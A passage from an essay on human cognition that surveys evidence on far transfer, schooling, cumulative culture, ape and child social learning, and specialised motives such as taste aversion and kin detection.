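The story alone therefore helped about 20 students in every 100, and the hint helped another 45. The hint did not explain how rays were like soldiers, but most students could work out the rest once they knew the story was relevant. Their main difficulty had been noticing its relevance. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint helped, and compared the problem to remembering to carry out an errand at the right moment.

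The likely reason is that people search their memories by subject, so a tumour reminds them of hospitals and operations, not fortresses. Changing the setting makes the connection even harder to notice. When students met the puzzle six minutes after the story and in a different context, the story did not help.

Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that students who compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it on the puzzle. Adding a statement of the general principle to a single story did not help. Cheng, Holyoak and their colleagues found something similar with Wason's card task, where logic lessons worked only if the teacher also used examples.

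These results are a problem for Pinker's suggestion that people understand abstract subjects by analogy, since most students missed an analogy they had read minutes earlier. Pinker could reply that children do not have to discover the metaphors he has in mind, because everyday language already contains them. People may also notice more analogies in subjects they know well. When Kevin Dunbar sat in on molecular biology lab meetings in the 1990s, he heard scientists use analogies often, but they nearly always compared one biological case with another.

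### Lessons in chess and music

Practising a demanding activity could help people in other fields by improving their memory or reasoning, even if they rarely see that two problems are alike. This is the usual argument for teaching chess to schoolchildren. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive tests. But people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

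To find out whether lessons cause the difference, Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on children given chess lessons, music lessons or working memory training. On average, chess lessons raised scores on other skills by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Music lessons raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations and working memory training by 0.12.

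But in many of these experiments, the comparison group carried on as usual. Children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher may try harder on the next test, whatever the activity is. Better experiments give the comparison group a new activity too. In those, the benefit of music fell to 0.03 and that of working-memory training to 0.05. Only one chess experiment had such a comparison group, and it found a benefit of 0.10. Working-memory training did show clear near transfer, improving performance on other memory tasks by 0.44.

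Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise a larger analysis that combined 14 earlier ones, with nearly 22,000 participants, and also covered video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It was zero when they counted only experiments with an active comparison group and allowed for unpublished results. They also found no sign that some kinds of training worked better than others.

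Other researchers are more optimistic. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* reports gains in self-control and in some kinds of mathematics. Gobet and Sala reply that even if training had no effect, a few experiments would find one by chance. In 2019, Ronny Scherer and two colleagues pooled studies of programming lessons and found moderate gains in other skills, including mathematics, but programming and mathematics have much in common.

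Gobet and Sala go too far when they write that far-transfer effects "do not exist". The average effects they report are compatible with a very small benefit, and most of the training was short compared with the years children spend at school. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that a course of chess or memory exercises makes children noticeably better at unrelated subjects.

### Arithmetic in the market and at school

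Transfer can fail even within arithmetic. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children in Kolkata and Delhi who sell goods in markets. Researchers posing as customers bought odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. They asked for the total (37 rupees) and paid with a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the children got each sale right by the second attempt, and most did the arithmetic in their heads. Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit in a standard school test.

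The researchers then compared market children in Delhi with pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. They also gave both groups a word problem about a boy called Vishal, who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys different amounts of two vegetables. The children had to say, without paper, how much money he had left.

| | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
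| Imaginary market sales, with paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| The problem about Vishal, without paper | 36% | 1% |

The two groups calculated in different ways. To multiply 43 by 11, a market child might take ten 43s and add one more. Many schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them up, and some made tally marks. These written methods were too slow for selling vegetables and very hard to do without paper.

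The market children's skill carried over to new sales, so they had not just memorised prices, but they did less well as the sales became less like their own. In Delhi, 96% could work out the cost of their own goods at the usual price, 88% at a new price, and 61% when the problem involved two items sold in unfamiliar units. When a sum had no real-world setting, more than half of them turned to pen and paper, and apparently to school methods they had only half learned.

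Noticing a connection was the main difficulty with the tumour puzzle, but not with the abstract sums given to market children. When the researchers suggested that the children think of a sum as a sale, their scores did not improve. Encouragement made the children less anxious but no more accurate.

The paper's title overstates the result. With pencil and paper and plenty of time, the schoolchildren did very well on imaginary market sales, so their school arithmetic did apply to buying and selling. They lacked a quick way to do several steps in their heads. The groups also differed in other ways, since nobody chose at random which children would work. For example, the Delhi schoolchildren in the written test had completed about one more year of school on average.

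### Does school make people more intelligent?

Schooling provides the best evidence that learning can have broad effects. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. People with higher scores tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would be misleading. Some of the studies therefore used changes in the law that kept nearly everyone at school longer, and others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

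Schooling does raise IQ scores, but it may not raise general ability. IQ tests include vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles that reward careful work under time pressure, all of which children practise at school. Ritchie and two colleagues studied Scottish people who were tested at 11 and again at about 70, and found that education seemed to have improved particular skills rather than *g*. If so, schooling has broad effects because it teaches many different things, which is compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory.

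Some people also appear to be better than others at learning in general. Sala and Gobet note that general cognitive ability predicts success at school and at work. People with high fluid intelligence also tend to learn unfamiliar, complicated tasks faster. Good teaching may reduce that advantage. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students using educational software with feedback and repeated practice started with very different levels of knowledge but improved at surprisingly similar rates.

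### Learning anything and transferring everything

People have a general capacity to learn new fields. Faloon, an ordinary student, learned a skill that none of his ancestors had needed, and other ordinary people learn chess, programming or bookkeeping. However, most of the evidence suggests that learning a skill does not improve performance in unrelated fields. Someone uses the same eyes to read and to watch birds, but years of reading will not sharpen her eyesight. Similarly, people could use one general mechanism to learn both chess and algebra even if practising chess did not improve that mechanism.

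The failure of far transfer is therefore weak evidence against domain-general mechanisms. It also does not show that the mind consists of evolved modules, because the narrow skills in these experiments, such as recognising chess positions and memorising digits by treating them as race times, are learned.

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth tested whether practice at one task made people better at another, but they recognized that they had not tested whether it helped people learn the other task faster. A chess master who takes up medicine may know how to study and use criticism, and these habits could help her learn faster even if her first diagnoses are no better than anyone else's. But Simon and Chase estimated that becoming an expert takes about ten years of intense practice, and a general capacity to learn does not remove the need for those years in each new field.

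## How much human competence comes from culture?

Steve Faloon had to invent his system for remembering digits, while the second runner improved faster because the researchers taught it to him. People learn most of what they know from others, and some techniques have improved over so many generations that no one person could have invented them. Researchers call this process cumulative culture.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that cumulative culture explains how humans came to live almost everywhere on land. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they think Pinker's "cognitive niche" account greatly overestimates what individuals can work out for themselves.

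### Starving where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy, although the Central Inuit had lived in the region for centuries and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

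Getting that fat in winter is hard. Seals breathe through holes in the sea ice, and a hunter has to look for holes under snow, because on bare ice the seals would hear him coming. He opens a hole and smells it to check that a seal still uses it. Then he feels the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He covers most of the hole again, leaves a bit of down over the gap, and stands still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. His harpoon has a detachable head on a line, so he can hold on to the seal until it tires. The fat fuels a carved stone lamp, which the family needs to melt ice for drinking water because there are no trees to burn.

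Franklin's men had about two years to work all this out and failed. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and his crew survived.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Franklin's men. More than a hundred men, many of them ill, needed food in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups, whereas Amundsen had only six companions. But Boyd and colleagues give a second case, in which the people were living in their own homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, its bows and the three-pronged spears it used for fishing. People remembered these tools but could not make them, and for about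 40 years they caught few of the fish in their own streams. Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools around 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

### Does copying require understanding?

People often follow useful practices without knowing why they work. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and long soaking and toasting make it safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time, so a cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong. Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give different explanations for the taboo.

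Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but Boyd and colleagues argue that this cannot by itself explain human success. Suppose that working out a good hunting method brings in 10 units of food but uses up 2 in wasted effort, which leaves 8. The first imitators avoid that effort and get the full 10, so imitation spreads. As it does, more people copy somebody who copied somebody else, and more of them end up with methods that no longer suit the conditions. Imitation stops spreading once it also yields only 8, and the group is then no better off than if nobody had copied. Culture helps only if people do something more, such as copying only when a problem is too hard to solve alone, improving what they copy, or choosing the most successful person to copy.

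In 2019, Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested whether such a process could improve a device that nobody understood. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. On the last attempt, the first students' wheels averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' wheels averaged 146, when the maximum was about 154. The students then judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average, and the last students got 4.5.

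In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but speeds rose no faster. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how unevenly they are arranged at the start, and most theories mentioned at most one of these factors. Students who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse.

The anthropologist Olivier Morin objects in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects, so they were not choosing at random. The experiment also did not compare a chain's 25 attempts with 25 attempts by one person, who might have done just as well. Interviews with skilled Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania support Morin's point, because the bow-makers understood some of a bow's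 mechanical trade-offs but not others.

### Technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, agree that nobody working alone could acquire all the knowledge needed to survive in the Arctic. But they think everybody is clever enough to acquire each piece of it, and that this ability, which they call technical reasoning, makes cumulative technology possible. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see that a saw might cut a board, because in both cases something hard, thin and sharp meets something softer. People find such knowledge difficult to put into words, so they may understand a tool better than their explanations suggest.

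Osiurak's group also found a fault in the wheel experiment. The students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group repeated the experiment with longer tests and without that option. This time understanding rose along with speed.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run with 90 people in Sweden. Wheels again became faster. The written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. But scores on the original kind of test were not related to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels, perhaps because people had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare pictures. People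 do seem to learn something about a device as they improve it, but none of the three experiments shows whether the learning causes the improvement or results from it.

Appealing ideas can also stop a solution from improving as people pass it on. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people, arranged in chains of successive generations, to feed virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient. Scores rose from one generation to the next when all the plants were grey. They showed no clear improvement when the plants were coloured, and many people matched the nutrients to the flowers, mixing red and blue for a purple one, at about five times the necessary cost.

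Whether people need to understand a technique also depends on how much their surroundings change. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, ran an online fishing game in which 1,093 players could leave advice for the next generation. They passed on the advice of successful players more often. When each bait kept catching the same fish, 96% of the final messages named a bait and only 24% named a fish. When the baits' effects reversed every generation, 79% named the fish worth catching. But 80% still named a bait, mostly to explain which fish it caught, and this information was often out of date by the next generation. Players' choices improved over the generations only when the baits stayed the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people need to know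 why a technique works to adapt it to new materials or tasks. So blind copying could preserve a good bow design for centuries, but it doesn't explain well how people enter a new domain.

Osiurak and Reynaud regard technical reasoning as specific to the physical world and separate from fluid intelligence, so their account does not imply that a general-purpose intelligence does this work. They locate technical reasoning in a left parietal area that fluid-intelligence puzzles do not activate.

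### Apes and toddlers

If culture accounts for so much, the important difference between humans and other apes may be how well they learn from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as cups moved and choosing the larger of two amounts. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

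| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Quantities only | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans are not simply more intelligent in general. In their view, children begin with an ape's understanding of objects and number, and use special social skills to learn the rest from the people around them.

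Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, reply that the children had advantages unrelated to their species. The children had grown up in families that pointed at things and handed things over, and they sat with a parent during testing, while apes from sanctuaries were tested through a barrier. In an earlier comparison of this kind, the only two apes that people had raised understood pointing about as well as the children did. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their apes approached new things more boldly than the children and had lived in close contact with people, though that is not the same as growing up in a family.

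The physical results are also less clear than they seem. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons scored much as apes had, which suggests that the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, and a toddler who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee may well be developing a much stronger general intelligence. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general advantage at age two, but not in adults.

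### Cognitive gadgets

Herrmann and colleagues think that natural selection gave humans special mechanisms for social learning. The British psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees, arguing in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that imitation, language and mindreading (the ability to work out what others think) are products of culture. She compares them to reading, for which adults have a specialised brain area although nobody evolved to read. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, her theory is new in claiming that culture changes how the mind works as well as what it knows.

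Heyes allows for some genetic differences between humans and other apes, which she calls a starter kit. *The cultural evolution of teaching* lists greater tolerance of other people and attention to them, a stronger ability to learn associations, and better executive control, which keeps a person's mind on a goal. These help with all kinds of learning. If she is right, most of what genetic evolution added to the ape mind is domain-general, and children build the specialised mechanisms with other people's help.

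Heyes's evidence is strongest for imitation. To copy a smile, a baby has to match a face she can see with movements of her own face, which she can't see. Heyes thinks babies learn the connection from mirrors and from adults who copy their expressions. If so, newborns should be unable to imitate. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported no sign of imitation in 106 infants during the first nine weeks of life, contrary to well-known experiments from the 1970s. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, Jones (2012) showed 160 toddlers two easy arm movements 18 times each. Almost none under two copied either movement, though younger children did copy the result, which was hitting a cup. Training can also reverse the connection. Caroline Catmur, Heyes and a colleague had adults practise moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards,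 seeing an index finger move primed the muscles of their little finger.

For mindreading, Heyes draws on evidence from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools for them opened in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first generation of signers had few signs for mental states and did badly on false-belief tests even as adults. Two years later they had learned more of these signs from younger signers, and their scores had risen.

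The same sign language is a serious problem for Heyes's account of language. The children had no grammatical language to copy, yet within a few years they had made one. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of her work, notes that she does not claim to settle the question, which is outside her specialism. Her account of mindreading has a similar problem. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which someone looked for an object that had moved while he was away. The apes looked first where he wrongly believed it was, though no one had taught them about beliefs. Heyes replies that simpler processes could guide their eyes.

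A more general objection is that the starter kit is vague. Almost any difference between children and apes could be due to "more attention" or "better learning", so the theory needs a threshold for how much more is enough. Rival theories also have gaps. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* describes the view that babies are born sensitive to direct gaze and to the special voice adults use with them, and that these signals mark information as worth learning. But babies experience both from birth and could learn their significance quickly. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses the possibility that human babies spend months watching their carers because they develop mentally before they can move around, while young chimpanzees are already exploring. If so, part of the difference in social learning could come from how late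 human babies start moving around.

### How schooling changes reasoning

Culture can also affect how people reason from what they are told. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave logic problems to villagers in Central Asia, some of whom had never been to school. In one problem, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Unschooled villagers often said that they had never been there and could not know. They did better when the subject was familiar, such as where cotton grows, and people with even a little schooling usually answered both kinds of problem. Luria concluded that schooling and collective farming had created a new way of thinking.

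Schooled people can usually read, so literacy might explain why they do better on logic problems. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy and schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia, who learn their own script from friends and relatives outside school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing this script did little for people's performance on logic problems, while schooling in English helped.

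But unschooled people could reason logically. Scribner quoted a Kpelle farmer, also from Liberia, whom researchers had asked about a stranger called Mr Smith. He replied, in effect, that if he knew the man he could answer, but he did not know him, so he could not. He had made a conditional argument about his own situation without help. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave problems with unfamiliar premises to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling. The adults reasoned more accurately when the researchers set the problems on another planet, where nobody's experience could apply.

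Schooling seems mainly to teach people to accept a premise for the sake of argument and ignore everything else they know. This is a habit rather than a new mental mechanism, but mathematics depends on it, since students have to reason about triangles in general without bringing in facts about a particular real one.

### Is cumulative culture only human?

Two experiments in 2024 showed that animals can learn from others something they apparently cannot discover for themselves. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that hid sugar water behind two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red one and drink. No bee worked this out for itself, even when colonies had the box for up to 24 days. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first step, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them. Edwin van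 Leeuwen and colleagues found something similar with 66 chimpanzees in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and shut the drawer. None managed it in three months, but after the researchers trained two chimpanzees, 14 others learned from them.

In both cases people designed the solution and taught the first animal, so the experiments show that animals can pass on such a skill but not that they would build one up over generations. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman nevertheless argued in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it accumulates. Leafcutter ants also inherit something that has improved over a very long time, because each new queen carries a piece of her mother's fungus garden to her own nest. But in their view animal traditions eventually stop improving, while people keep finding new things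 to improve. They suggest that this is because people can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals, as when someone makes a tool in order to make another tool. Duncan gives the multiple-demand network a similar role.

### What is left for individual minds to explain?

Mathematics is a clear case of cumulative culture. Babylonian scribes were solving quadratic problems nearly 4,000 years ago. Indian mathematicians had rules for calculating with zero by the seventh century, and Europeans developed modern algebraic notation only in the sixteenth and seventeenth. A student today can learn all of this by 18, though no student could have invented it. Wallace was comparing Cambridge students, who had inherited this work, with people who had not, which makes his puzzle easier to solve.

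But a mind has to be able to learn what a culture passes on. In Kyoto, a chimpanzee named Ai learned to use the numerals 0 to 9 over many years of training, and each new numeral took her about as long as the one before. Children also learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly, but soon afterward they understand how the rest of the list works. Ai had teachers and symbols, so a lack of culture can't fully explain the difference.

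Social learning also requires learners whose own behaviour is worth copying. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* presents a model in which social learning does not take hold among individuals who can represent very little about their surroundings, because their behaviour is too unreliable a guide for others. It also does not take hold among those who can represent nearly everything, because they don't need it.

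Culture therefore explains why a modern engineer can do far more than a forager with the same brain, but not why both can learn engineering when a chimpanzee cannot. Humans may have a stronger general capacity for learning and planning, as Heyes's starter kit and Morgan and Feldman's argument suggest, or more specialised mechanisms for tools, language and other minds. The cultural evidence fits either explanation, since a society could build up mathematics as long as its learners could grasp each next step, whichever kind of mechanism they used.

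## Are human motives more specialised than human reasoning?

An engineer can use the same knowledge to build a hospital or a missile, so what people can do does not determine what they want. On one common view, people have a single flexible reasoning ability and many separate drives, each of which responds to particular cues. Chiappe and MacDonald's example of a hungry child who can use anything she knows to get food fits this view. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) would accept the separate drives but not the single reasoning ability, since they think reasoning also depends largely on specialised systems, each of which responds to cues from its own domain.

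### Why people do not simply want fitness

Selection favours whatever raises fitness, but it did not make people want fitness itself. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that expecting it to do so confuses a process with its products. Selection left animals with mechanisms that worked for their ancestors, and animals use those mechanisms in whatever conditions they now meet. Biologists often say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. For example, a thirsty man drinks because his blood has become too salty, and he need not expect drinking to help him leave descendants.

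Evolution would also have had difficulty building a desire for fitness. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, start from David Hume's point that no fact about the world implies what anyone ought to do. The same man may be one woman's husband and another's father, and the two women could not learn just from observing him that they should feel differently from each other about him. This supports Cosmides and Tooby's argument that learners need inborn standards of success that differ by domain.

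This argument shows that some standards must be inborn, but not how many. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett suggest adding a drive to the list only when people could not have derived it from the others. Walking needs no drive of its own, for example, because people walk to get other things they want. Food and sex need separate drives, because no standard for judging meals could also pick out a good mate. This test is a better way to count drives than listing the problems our ancestors faced. But their list includes separate standards for snakes, spiders, habitats and being watched, and nobody has shown that all of these pass the test.

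The argument also doesn't rule out a desire for fitness in a species that understands heredity. Humans have had very little time to evolve such a desire, since Hamilton didn't publish his rule about helping relatives until 1964.

### Bright, noisy water

Some of the best evidence for specialised motives comes from rats. In the 1960s many psychologists assumed that animals could learn to connect any signal with any consequence. Garcia and Koelling tested this assumption in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). They gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with each lick. They gave some of the rats electric shocks and made others ill with radiation or a lithium injection. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light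 and noise.

Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any unusual taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if they had learned no connection. Michael Domjan and Van Miller found both effects in 1981, though neither lasted six hours.

To rule them out, Miller and Domjan gave rats both a shock and an illness, a day apart, but presented a taste or a light before only one of them. Four days after the second treatment, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness and a light that had come before shock. They showed no sign of having learned to associate a taste with shock or a light with illness.

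One-day-old rat pups also connected taste with illness, which suggests that adult rats don't do so only because they have learned from experience that stomach trouble follows food. The pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of cardboard, which the pups connected with shock. Although this is a textbook result, Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen studies have used the full design. The better-controlled ones support the finding.

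People can learn an aversion to a food they ate before becoming ill. Ilene Bernstein reported in 1978 that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that upset their stomachs were later much less likely to choose that ice cream. Patients can develop such an aversion even when they know that the drug made them ill.

These results support the idea that motives are specialised, but they also challenge the idea that reasoning is a single flexible process. The rats learned one connection easily but had great difficulty learning another, so at least some of their learning was specialised too.

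### How people recognise a brother or sister

Hamilton's rule implies that people should be more willing to help a brother than a stranger. They should also avoid having children with a brother. In *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues (2008) cite a study of women who had children with their brothers or fathers. Of these children, 54% died or had severe disabilities or birth defects, compared with 8.7% of the same women's children by unrelated men.

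People cannot see genetic relatedness, so Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that they rely on two cues that were dependable among foragers. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Younger siblings cannot use this cue for older ones, so they rely on the other, the number of years the two children live together.

The researchers tested this with questionnaires from more than 600 people, mostly of student age. Some reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 wrongs, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with the number of years the respondent had lived with the sibling before turning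 18.

| | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral objection to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had the newborn cue were willing to help and felt disgust however long they had lived with the sibling. People without it reached similar levels of both after about 14 to 18 years of living together.

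Years spent living together predicted these feelings even when people believed that the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, so the feelings do not depend only on beliefs about who is related. Moral objections to incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. The researchers considered whether people from stable or traditional families might simply disapprove more of incest, but that would not explain this difference.

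The evidence for the newborn cue is weaker than the evidence for years of living together. Lieberman and colleagues assumed, without asking, that people had seen their mother care for a sibling as a baby if they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that they had the same mother. In the study of helping, only 26 of the 128 answers about younger siblings came from people without the cue. The researchers also accept that people may be responding to other cues that closely accompany these two. Still, the simpler explanation that people grow fond of those they live with would account for the helping but not for the disgust.

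If people rely on such cues, the cues should sometimes mislead them. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in communal nurseries and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in each other. Avoiding suitable partners did not improve their fitness, but growing up together had given them a cue that they were siblings. But the effect may be weaker than this suggests. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised in kibbutzim for a 2009 paper, many recalled being attracted to some of their peers.

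### Quantities that set the strength of a motive

The two cues affected helping and sexual disgust similarly, although these are very different responses. To explain this, Lieberman and colleagues propose that the brain combines the cues into one estimate of kinship, which influences both. Tooby and colleagues call a stored quantity of this kind an internal regulatory variable. Its size affects how strongly a person feels a desire or an aversion, but it is not itself a belief or a desire, and the person may not be aware of it.

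Another example is the weight a person gives to somebody else's welfare compared with her own, called a welfare trade-off ratio. If her ratio is *w*, she will help when *C* < *wB*, where *C* is the cost to her and *B* is the benefit to the other person. Suppose her ratio for a cousin is 0.5. She will give up something worth 3 to her if he gains 10 (0.5 × 10 = 5), but not if he gains only 4 (0.5 × 4 = 2). Hamilton's rule has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of *w*, but *w* can change with circumstances, unlike relatedness. On this account, people get angry partly to make somebody give more weight to their welfare.

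They think foragers use such variables too. A forager deciding whether to bother with a nut or an animal has to consider how rich it is in calories, how much of it she will get, how long it takes to find, and how long to prepare. Models that include all four quantities predict foragers' choices better than models that include only calories. This shows that foragers take account of these things, but it is weak evidence that the brain stores four separate numbers for each food. A forager who simply remembered which trips had been worth the effort might choose in much the same way.

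### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has suggested that learning and motives depend on two interacting systems in the brain, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain, starts without knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the inborn drives. Its signals of reward and alarm influence what the rest of the brain learns to seek or avoid.

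Experiments on mice support the idea that some drives have their own circuits. In 2011 Scott Sternson's group used light to switch on a small set of cells in the hypothalamus, and well-fed mice began to eat within minutes. Yuki Oka and colleagues reported in 2015 that switching on certain cells in another small brain region made mice drink when they were not thirsty.

Hunger is relatively easy to explain, because genes can build a circuit that responds to hormones in the blood. It is harder to explain how genes could make a girl care about her sister, because she has to learn who her sister is, and genes cannot specify in advance which of her brain cells will come to represent that person.

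The genes probably specify only a crude cue, and the rest is learned. Newborn babies, for example, tend to follow a pattern of two blobs above a third, arranged like eyes and a mouth. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed in 1991 that an inborn mechanism outside the cortex causes this, and that it gives the cortex plenty of faces to learn from. Byrnes adds that parts of the learning subsystem come to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. Once they do, merely thinking about something can produce the feeling that the crude cue produced at first.

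This explanation works best when the cue is simple. Nobody has shown how the brainstem could detect "my mother is caring for a baby", and a child probably has to learn who her mother is before she can recognise the scene.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett doubt that motives and knowledge are so separate. To avoid snakes, an animal has to recognise a snake, judge how far away it is, and prefer a greater distance. Tooby and his colleagues treat these abilities and the preference as parts of one mechanism, because a fear without an object could not guide behaviour. Spelke's core knowledge is also hard to reconcile with a cortex that starts without knowledge, unless older parts of the brain supply that core knowledge.

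### Comparing, learning and arguing

Even if drives are separate, people have to choose between them. A father who fears snakes will go closer to a python that has seized his child. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett infer that the brain must convert different kinds of value to a common scale, because otherwise nobody could weigh fear against love, or the pleasure of ice cream against the effort of fetching it.

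Some direct evidence supports such a scale. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded brain cells in monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. Some cells in the frontal lobe responded according to how much the monkey valued the juice it chose, whichever juice that was. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people choosing among snacks, souvenirs and money. Activity in one area low in the frontal lobes rose with the value of all three. A later study by Daniel McNamee and two colleagues found that patterns of activity in one part of this region reflected value in general, while those in another part depended on the kind of item.

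A common scale of value is a general mechanism, but it does not make the drives general. People pay for bread and umbrellas in the same currency but buy them for different reasons. The scale also makes it easier for new things to acquire value. John Wolfe reported in 1936 that chimpanzees would work for tokens they could exchange for food. People work for money in the same way, and for more distant goals, such as a degree or a proof.

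Such goals might only be means of satisfying older drives, and a token that no longer bought anything would presumably lose its appeal. But the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can outlast the need that produced it. His example was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming rich. It is hard to rule out that an older drive, such as a desire for company or adventure, sustains the longing. Even so, no inborn cue could have specified ships, so the sailor's motive had at least acquired a new object.

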